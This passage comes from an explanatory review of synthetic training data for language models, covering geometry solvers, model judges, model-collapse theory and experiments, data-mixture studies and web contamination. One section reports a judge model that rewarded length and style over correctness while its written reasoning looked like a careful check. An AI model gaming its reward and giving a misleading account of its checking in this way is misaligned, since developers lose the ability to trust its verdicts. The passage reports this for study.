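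The engine with its student should be compared with the engine alone, since the student relies on the engine for every deduction. The older methods were also stronger than they first appeared. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined existing symbolic techniques and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop, with a five-minute limit for each. AlphaGeometry therefore solved four more problems than the untrained programs.

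The lead grew in the next version. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports training on about 300 million theorems, with auxiliary points in half of the proofs. On 50 olympiad problems, the engine solved 16 alone and 42 with the language models, while the first AlphaGeometry solved 27. A better search procedure also contributed to the gain.

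Later systems differ widely in how much data they use. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a rival system, TongGeometry, extracted 6 billion problems. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that solved 44 of the 50 with only 13,000 training examples. The team made the generated problems harder as training went on. They also started from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which presumably already contained much of what AlphaGeometry had to learn from scratch.

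### Better wording from a weaker writer

Rephrasing usually involves no checker, so any gain must come from the generator's knowledge or from how it presents the text. Hugging Face and Roberts et al. both found that small generators can help larger students, which is the strongest evidence that presentation contributes.

However, a larger student isn't necessarily more capable than its generator. These generators had finished training, often on trillions of tokens, while the students were just starting. A cleaner test would compare two equally strong students, one further trained on the original pages and the other on rewrites from a model it already outscores on every subject.

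Singh and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They trained one copy of PaLM 2 on a human solution to each of about 5,000 mathematics problems, and another on a correct solution to each that the model had written. The second copy did better, though both sets of solutions reached the same answers. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

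Li, Sun and Deng's theory offers a related explanation. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a student that must reproduce one of them also has to learn which one the author chose, which takes 10 bits of information unrelated to correctness. A student rewarded for any correct solution doesn't need that information, but this only works if it can already find a correct solution sometimes.

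### Where no checker exists

Most writing has no answer key, so developers score it with model judges and rubrics. Li, Sun and Deng tested one such judge in their own unfinished projects by having it mark 1,000 answers 16 times each against lists of criteria. It gave the same verdict on every criterion all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. Training with this judge still worked, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. They attribute this to random errors cancelling out.

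Consistent errors don't cancel out. Another judge had to infer unstated criteria from each conversation, and each new version was trained on the previous version's verdicts. Each version accepted fewer of the same fixed set of answers, until the judge rejected almost all of them, though its individual criticisms looked reasonable throughout.

A third judge, for mathematics, code and logic, learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. The correct solutions in its training examples had all come from Google's Gemini models, which write at length, and the incorrect ones from Xiaomi's terser MiMo. The judge's training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled, and its written reasoning still read like a careful check of the mathematics. Balancing the sources fixed the problem, but the researchers could detect it only because those subjects have right answers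 to test against, so the same problem in a judge of short stories could go unnoticed.

Some judges trained on one subject also work well on others. Li, Sun and Deng cite JudgeRLVR, a judge that was trained only to tell whether mathematical answers were correct and then outperformed specialised judges on code, logic and general reasoning. Many answers in those subjects are also simply right or wrong, so the result is weak evidence that such a judge would work on essays or advice.

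Li, Sun and Deng recommend keeping the judge fixed while the student changes, which prevents drift but preserves any bias the judge started with. Contested facts are the hardest case, because people disagree about what an unbiased judge would accept. If the convergence result for simple models carries over, a developer who repeatedly filtered essays on the causes of a war through one judge would end up with a student that favors the same explanation as the judge, however varied the first essays were.

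## Does quality fall at the mixtures used in practice?

Model-written text makes up about 30% of Nemotron-CC, about 40% of phi-4's training text and probably well over half of K2-Horizon's. In the best-known collapse experiment the share was 100%, because Shumailov and colleagues discarded the old data in each generation and trained the next model only on what the previous one had written. Developers instead keep their human text and add model-written text to it.

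### Why keeping old data limits the error

In the height example, the true variance is again 100 cm², and each batch holds n = 100 heights. The first batch is measured and the later ones are generated. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose every model uses the true variance, so that only the mean can be wrong.

1. The first model's mean is off by e₁, the average error of the 100 measurements. The expected value of e₁² is variance/n, or 1 cm².
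2. The first model generates 100 heights. Their average is off by e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is a new sampling error of the same typical size.
3. If the new heights replace the old ones, the second model's mean is off by e₁ + e₂. If the developer keeps both batches, it is off by the average of e₁ and e₁ + e₂, which is e₁ + e₂/2.
4. The second model generates a third batch. If the developer keeps all three, the newest counts for a third, and the third model is off by e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3.

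The sampling errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After t models, the expected squared error is variance/n × t if each batch replaces the last. If the developer keeps everything, it is

variance/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²).

The sum in brackets approaches π²/6, about 1.645, and never passes it.

| Models trained | Human share of the kept data | Squared error, data kept | Squared error, data replaced |
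|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 cm² | 1 cm² |
| 10 | 10% | 1.55 cm² | 10 cm² |
| 100 | 1% | 1.63 cm² | 100 cm² |

The error stays small even as the human share falls toward zero, because each new batch has less effect on a larger pool. In this example, the squared error stays below twice the first model's, no matter how many heights each model contributes.

The calculation covers only random error. Suppose each generator also shifts its output by a fixed amount b, perhaps because its developer favours typical answers. If new data replaces the old, the total shift is 9b after ten models and 99b after a hundred. If the old data is kept, the shift after t models is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t), which is 1.9b after ten and 4.2b after a hundred. That sum has no upper limit, so keeping old data slows the growth of a consistent bias but doesn't stop it.

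### Tests on small language models

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved the 1.645 limit for linear regression and tested the idea on language models. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) found that the same limit holds for a large family of standard statistical models.

The language models had 9 million to 126 million parameters and were trained on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of model-written children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size. The researchers either replaced the old dataset with it or added it to the existing data, then trained a new model. The table gives the loss on the original stories, where lower is better.

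| Model and sampling | First model | Fourth, data kept | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not given |

A loss of 1.82 means the model predicts about as well as a guess among 6 equally likely tokens, while a loss of 9.85 corresponds to a guess among about 19,000, little better than picking a token at random. The low temperature did most of that damage. But when the researchers kept the old data, the temperature hardly mattered over four generations, even though models had written three quarters of the fourth model's training text.

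The models that kept their data also trained on more text, so the researchers ran a control that discarded the old data but generated a larger set each time, to match the size of the accumulated data. The small GPT-2's loss at the fourth model was 2.18 in this control, compared with 2.39 without the larger sets and 1.74 when the old data was kept, so the quantity of text explains only part of the difference.

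Even without collapse, adding synthetic stories helped less than reusing the real ones when text was scarce. In a version with a fifth of the stories, the loss fell from 2.56 for the first model to 2.28 for the fourth when all data was kept. Training the first model on three passes over the original stories brought its loss down to 1.99.

Other kinds of model gave mixed results. The error of a model that generates molecular shapes stayed about constant over eight generations. The error of a model trained on celebrity faces rose slowly, even when all the data was kept. The generated faces still varied in sex and other broad features but mostly lost glasses and accessories. All these models are small. The "real" stories also came from GPT models, so the language results are evidence about models imitating other models but little evidence about rare human writing.

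### Training on a sample of the pile

If developers keep all earlier data, each model costs more to train than the last. A developer with a fixed budget would instead train on a sample of the accumulated data, which would contain less and less human text. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested this in five settings, including pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning on instructions. The loss was higher than when models trained on all the data, but lower than when new synthetic data replaced the old data. It rose slowly and usually levelled off.

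The same thing happens in the height example. If every model trains on 100 heights drawn at random from the pile, the squared error after ten models is about 2.6 times the first model's, and it levels off at about 2.9 times. Part of that error comes from using a sample of 100, and that part doesn't accumulate.

Kazdan and colleagues also worked out what happens to the spread of the heights when each model has to estimate it and keeps all the data. On average, the fraction of the variance that survives forever is

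sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

which is 98.4% for n = 100. A typical chain that replaces its data keeps only about 36% after 100 generations.

They repeated the comparison on larger language models, fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 human-rated examples. The models collapsed when their output replaced the human-rated examples, but not when it was added to them. They also found that a little synthetic data lowered the loss when real data was scarce, while any amount raised it when real data was plentiful. This applies to a generator that has learned from the same data as its student and has no other information to add.

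### Eight meanings of collapse

When image models trained on real faces plus a growing number of generated ones, their error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that keeping the real data only delays the decline, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that it prevents collapse.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the dispute to different definitions of collapse. One group used the word for any rise in error, while the other used it only for a rise without limit. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, often several in the same paper. The table combines closely related definitions and groups the findings under them.

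| What counts as collapse | If new data replaces old | If old data stays in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Error rises catastrophically or without limit | Yes | No, it levels off in most tests |
| Error rises at all, compared with real data alone | Yes | Often, by a limited amount |
| Variety shrinks to nothing | Yes | No, in the height example |
| Rare items disappear or categories blur together | Yes | Partly, as with the glasses |
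| Output appears that resembles nothing in the real data | Yes, as with the coloured jackrabbits | Little evidence |
| Extra data stops helping | Yes | Proved for simple models whose synthetic labels stay wrong |

Claims about collapse that sound contradictory often agree once it is clear how much real data each one involves. Xie and Hu write that a model in a self-consuming cycle "ultimately collapses". Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that recursive training makes error grow exponentially, but only if there is too little real data to limit it.

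Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that error won't explode in models pretrained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. They expect some rare material to disappear, and they leave open whether synthetic data will change how much a model gains from more text. The forecast gives most weight to studies that resemble real pretraining, and the most favourable of these came from Stanford researchers whose group overlaps with Schaeffer's. Even so, it is hard to fault the team's argument that nobody deletes the internet after training a model.

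### A third of the text, rephrased

The table leaves open whether synthetic text slows learning at the shares developers use, and that takes larger models to test. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They began with unfiltered Common Crawl pages and had Mistral-7B produce three kinds of text from them:

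- articles that restate a page in the style of Wikipedia
- lists of questions and answers that cover a page
- textbooks, for which the model first drew up a ten-chapter outline from a page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone

Each model trained on web text, synthetic text or a mixture of the two. The researchers measured loss on 15 collections of human-written English, such as books, court opinions and research papers.

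A mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text did best. At large budgets it reached a given loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens that web text alone needed. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text alone. Raising the rephrased share from 33% to 67% made little difference in most runs and gave slightly worse results for larger models.

Training on textbook text alone gave clearly higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with 67% textbook text was still worse than web text alone, but one with 33% was better after about 20 billion tokens. For small models and budgets, the best share was often under 5%.

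In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale. The best share of question-and-answer text was near 50% for small runs and fell toward 30% for larger ones. The 30% figure is rough because the search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. It is close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues predicted and confirmed for a different generator and cleaner web pages.

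These results bear on strong model collapse, the theorem that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops extra data from helping. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, such a limit would appear as a higher E, the loss that remains with unlimited text and parameters. Kang and colleagues estimated a lower E for every mixture with synthetic text than for web text alone. These estimates are fragile because they extrapolate from models of 3 billion parameters, but the 200-billion-token runs came within 0.41% of the losses that the fitted curves predicted.

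The theorem also assumes that the real training data matches the test data. Unfiltered web pages don't match books and court opinions, so rewriting them can bring the training text closer to the test data. But when the researchers compared simple word frequencies, raw web text was the closest to the tests.

Kazdan and colleagues found that synthetic data hurts when real data is plentiful. The result here probably differs because of the generator, Mistral-7B, which was already fully trained and encoded more knowledge than the students. The weak baseline also contributes to the difference, since filtering would have removed many of the pages that rephrasing improved.

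The paper describes the textbook results as a pattern that model collapse predicts, but they fit another explanation just as well. A chapter written from an outline leaves out most of the details on the original page, so the student model gets less information about the world even if no collapse occurs. The decline also came after one generation, and the study didn't test what happens if these students write the next dataset.

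Loss on English prose is a narrow test of the mixtures large developers choose. K2-Horizon's corpus is well above 30% synthetic, but much of the synthetic data beyond that level is worked mathematics and code, which these researchers left out of their tests. For those subjects, Roberts and colleagues found that the best synthetic share could reach 100%. No comparable study has tested K2-Horizon's mixture at the size its developers used.

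The best share also depends on how much human text the developer has. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) considers a developer who generates ever more text from a fixed corpus and trains on each new token once. The paper predicts that the loss will eventually rise again, as human text becomes a small part of the training and the model overfits to patterns in the generator's output. It avoids this by tuning how often the model repeats each kind of text.

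### Whether the order matters

Researchers usually shuffle real and synthetic text together. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) compares this with training on all the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards. It uses a model that learns one example at a time, roughly as language models do. In that model, shuffling leaves a permanent error that grows with the square of the synthetic share, as in strong model collapse, while training on the synthetic data first leaves none.

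The height example again shows why. Suppose the true average is 170 cm, the synthetic examples average 175 cm, and they make up 30% of the data. A model that sees the real and synthetic examples shuffled together settles at about 171.5 cm, and more of the same mixture won't change that. A model that sees all the synthetic examples first has an estimate of 175 cm when it reaches the real ones. If each real example then moves its estimate 1% of the remaining distance toward 170 cm, the error after 500 real examples is 5 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.03 cm.

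Synthetic data can still be useful in the first stage if it leaves the model closer to the truth than it would have been without it. That depends on the number of synthetic examples, how noisy their labels are and how far off they are.

Developers mostly do the reverse, concentrating generated reasoning and instructions in mid-training and post-training, after the model has trained on most of its web text. The theorem doesn't show that this is a mistake, because it measures how well a model fits the real data, and a developer building an assistant wants the last stages to make the model's output less like web pages. But the theorem does suggest a cheap experiment for anyone who uses synthetic text as a substitute for human text.

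In one small test, the choice between real and rewritten web text hardly mattered late in training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built an 8-billion-parameter model that learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. After pretraining, they tried three versions of mid-training, each adding 10 billion tokens to the same mathematics data. The added tokens were real web text, question-and-answer rewrites of web text, or both.

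| Text used in mid-training | Average over six tests | MMLU | School mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 0.373 | 0.298 | 0.140 | 0.049 |
| Real | 0.440 | 0.376 | 0.441 | 0.037 |
| Synthetic | 0.441 | 0.370 | 0.426 | 0.055 |
| Mixed | 0.439 | 0.370 | 0.431 | 0.031 |

The team chose real text because it gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics. With one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance. Mid-training added less than 1% to the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, which had already included both real and synthetic text, so any penalty from synthetic text would have been hard to detect.

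### Repeated rounds of instruction tuning

Developers are most likely to repeat the loop in post-training, because each new assistant can write examples for the next. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of this on five open models. In each round, the current model wrote new questions, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked and corrected the answers. The researchers added the results to the original human examples and retrained the same base model from scratch.

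The table gives the average percentage correct on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Self-Instruct is the method from 2022, and KITE is the researchers' own.

| Base model | Before tuning | Human examples only | Human plus Self-Instruct | Human plus KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
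| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

No model collapsed, but adding ordinary synthetic examples to the human ones made every model slightly worse than the human examples alone, even when the synthetic answers were verified. Correct answers evidently don't make up for poorly chosen questions, and a model that writes its own questions tends to write ones it can already answer. On school mathematics, training on synthetic data improved Llama 3 8B's estimated ability in skills it already had, such as handling money, but worsened it in weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

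KITE works against this in two ways. It finds the skills the model fails at and prompts for questions about them. It then samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, since these are neither too easy nor too hard. Llama 3.2 3B kept improving for nine rounds, with smaller gains each time.

The gains over human examples are under one point, and the tests cover mainly reasoning. The outside checker, gpt-5-mini, is a stronger model than the students, so they were partly learning from its answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the work as a study of self-written questions, not of a model improving entirely by itself.

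### Model-written text on the open web

Developers who generate data can choose its source, its share and its checks, while those who collect web pages get whatever people have published, including text from models nobody can identify. Estimates of how much model-written text there is start from unreliable numbers. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its models wrote about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at a thousandth of what people produce.

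At that rate, OpenAI's models wrote nearly 50 trillion tokens a year, about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole indexed web. Most of that text was private conversation. If users published one word in a hundred, the web gained about half a trillion model-written tokens a year, or 0.1% of its size. OpenAI's figure is nearly three years old and covers one company, so the total is now probably much larger. Model-written text must also make up a far larger share of new pages than of the whole web, and developers need new pages to train models on recent events.

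Filtering may not lower that share, because classifiers that select educational, well-written pages give high scores to the fluent, explanatory style of AI assistants. NVIDIA also found that its filter gave high scores to machine-translated advertisements.

Detectors meant to remove model-written pages often use predictability as a clue. Luo and colleagues compared human-written Wikipedia text with imitations by Llama 3 8B and found that the imitations were mostly easy to predict, at both low and high temperature, while the human text varied more in predictability. Text generated with KITE's sampling method was closer to the human pattern. Methods that make synthetic data more varied, and so better to train on, also make it harder to detect.

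An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose 10% of pages are model-written, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of human pages. Filtering lowers the model-written share to about 0.6% and discards one human page in twenty. If the detector catches only 60%, the share falls to about 4.5%. The human pages lost to a detector that looks for predictable text would mostly be plain or formulaic writing, such as instructions, legal notices and the work of people writing in a second language.

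Ott lists identifying synthetic content as one way to limit collapse, and Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos in which detecting machine-generated text reduced collapse. A simpler safeguard is to train on pages archived before late 2022, which contain little chatbot text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories already hold large collections of these pages, though they can't supply facts about later events.

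It is harder to tell whether contamination has already harmed pretraining, because developers improve their models, filters and training methods at the same time. The closest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues' tests of synthetic textbooks, since a published article that a chatbot wrote from a title resembles a chapter written from an outline. In large runs, the textbooks did no harm when they made up a third of the training mixture, but they did at two thirds. The comparison is loose because the textbooks all came from a single 2023 model and included no spam.

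A proper test would train matched models on pages from before and after late 2022, with and without a detector, and score them on events that both periods cover. It would also need separate scores for rare names, small languages and minority opinions.
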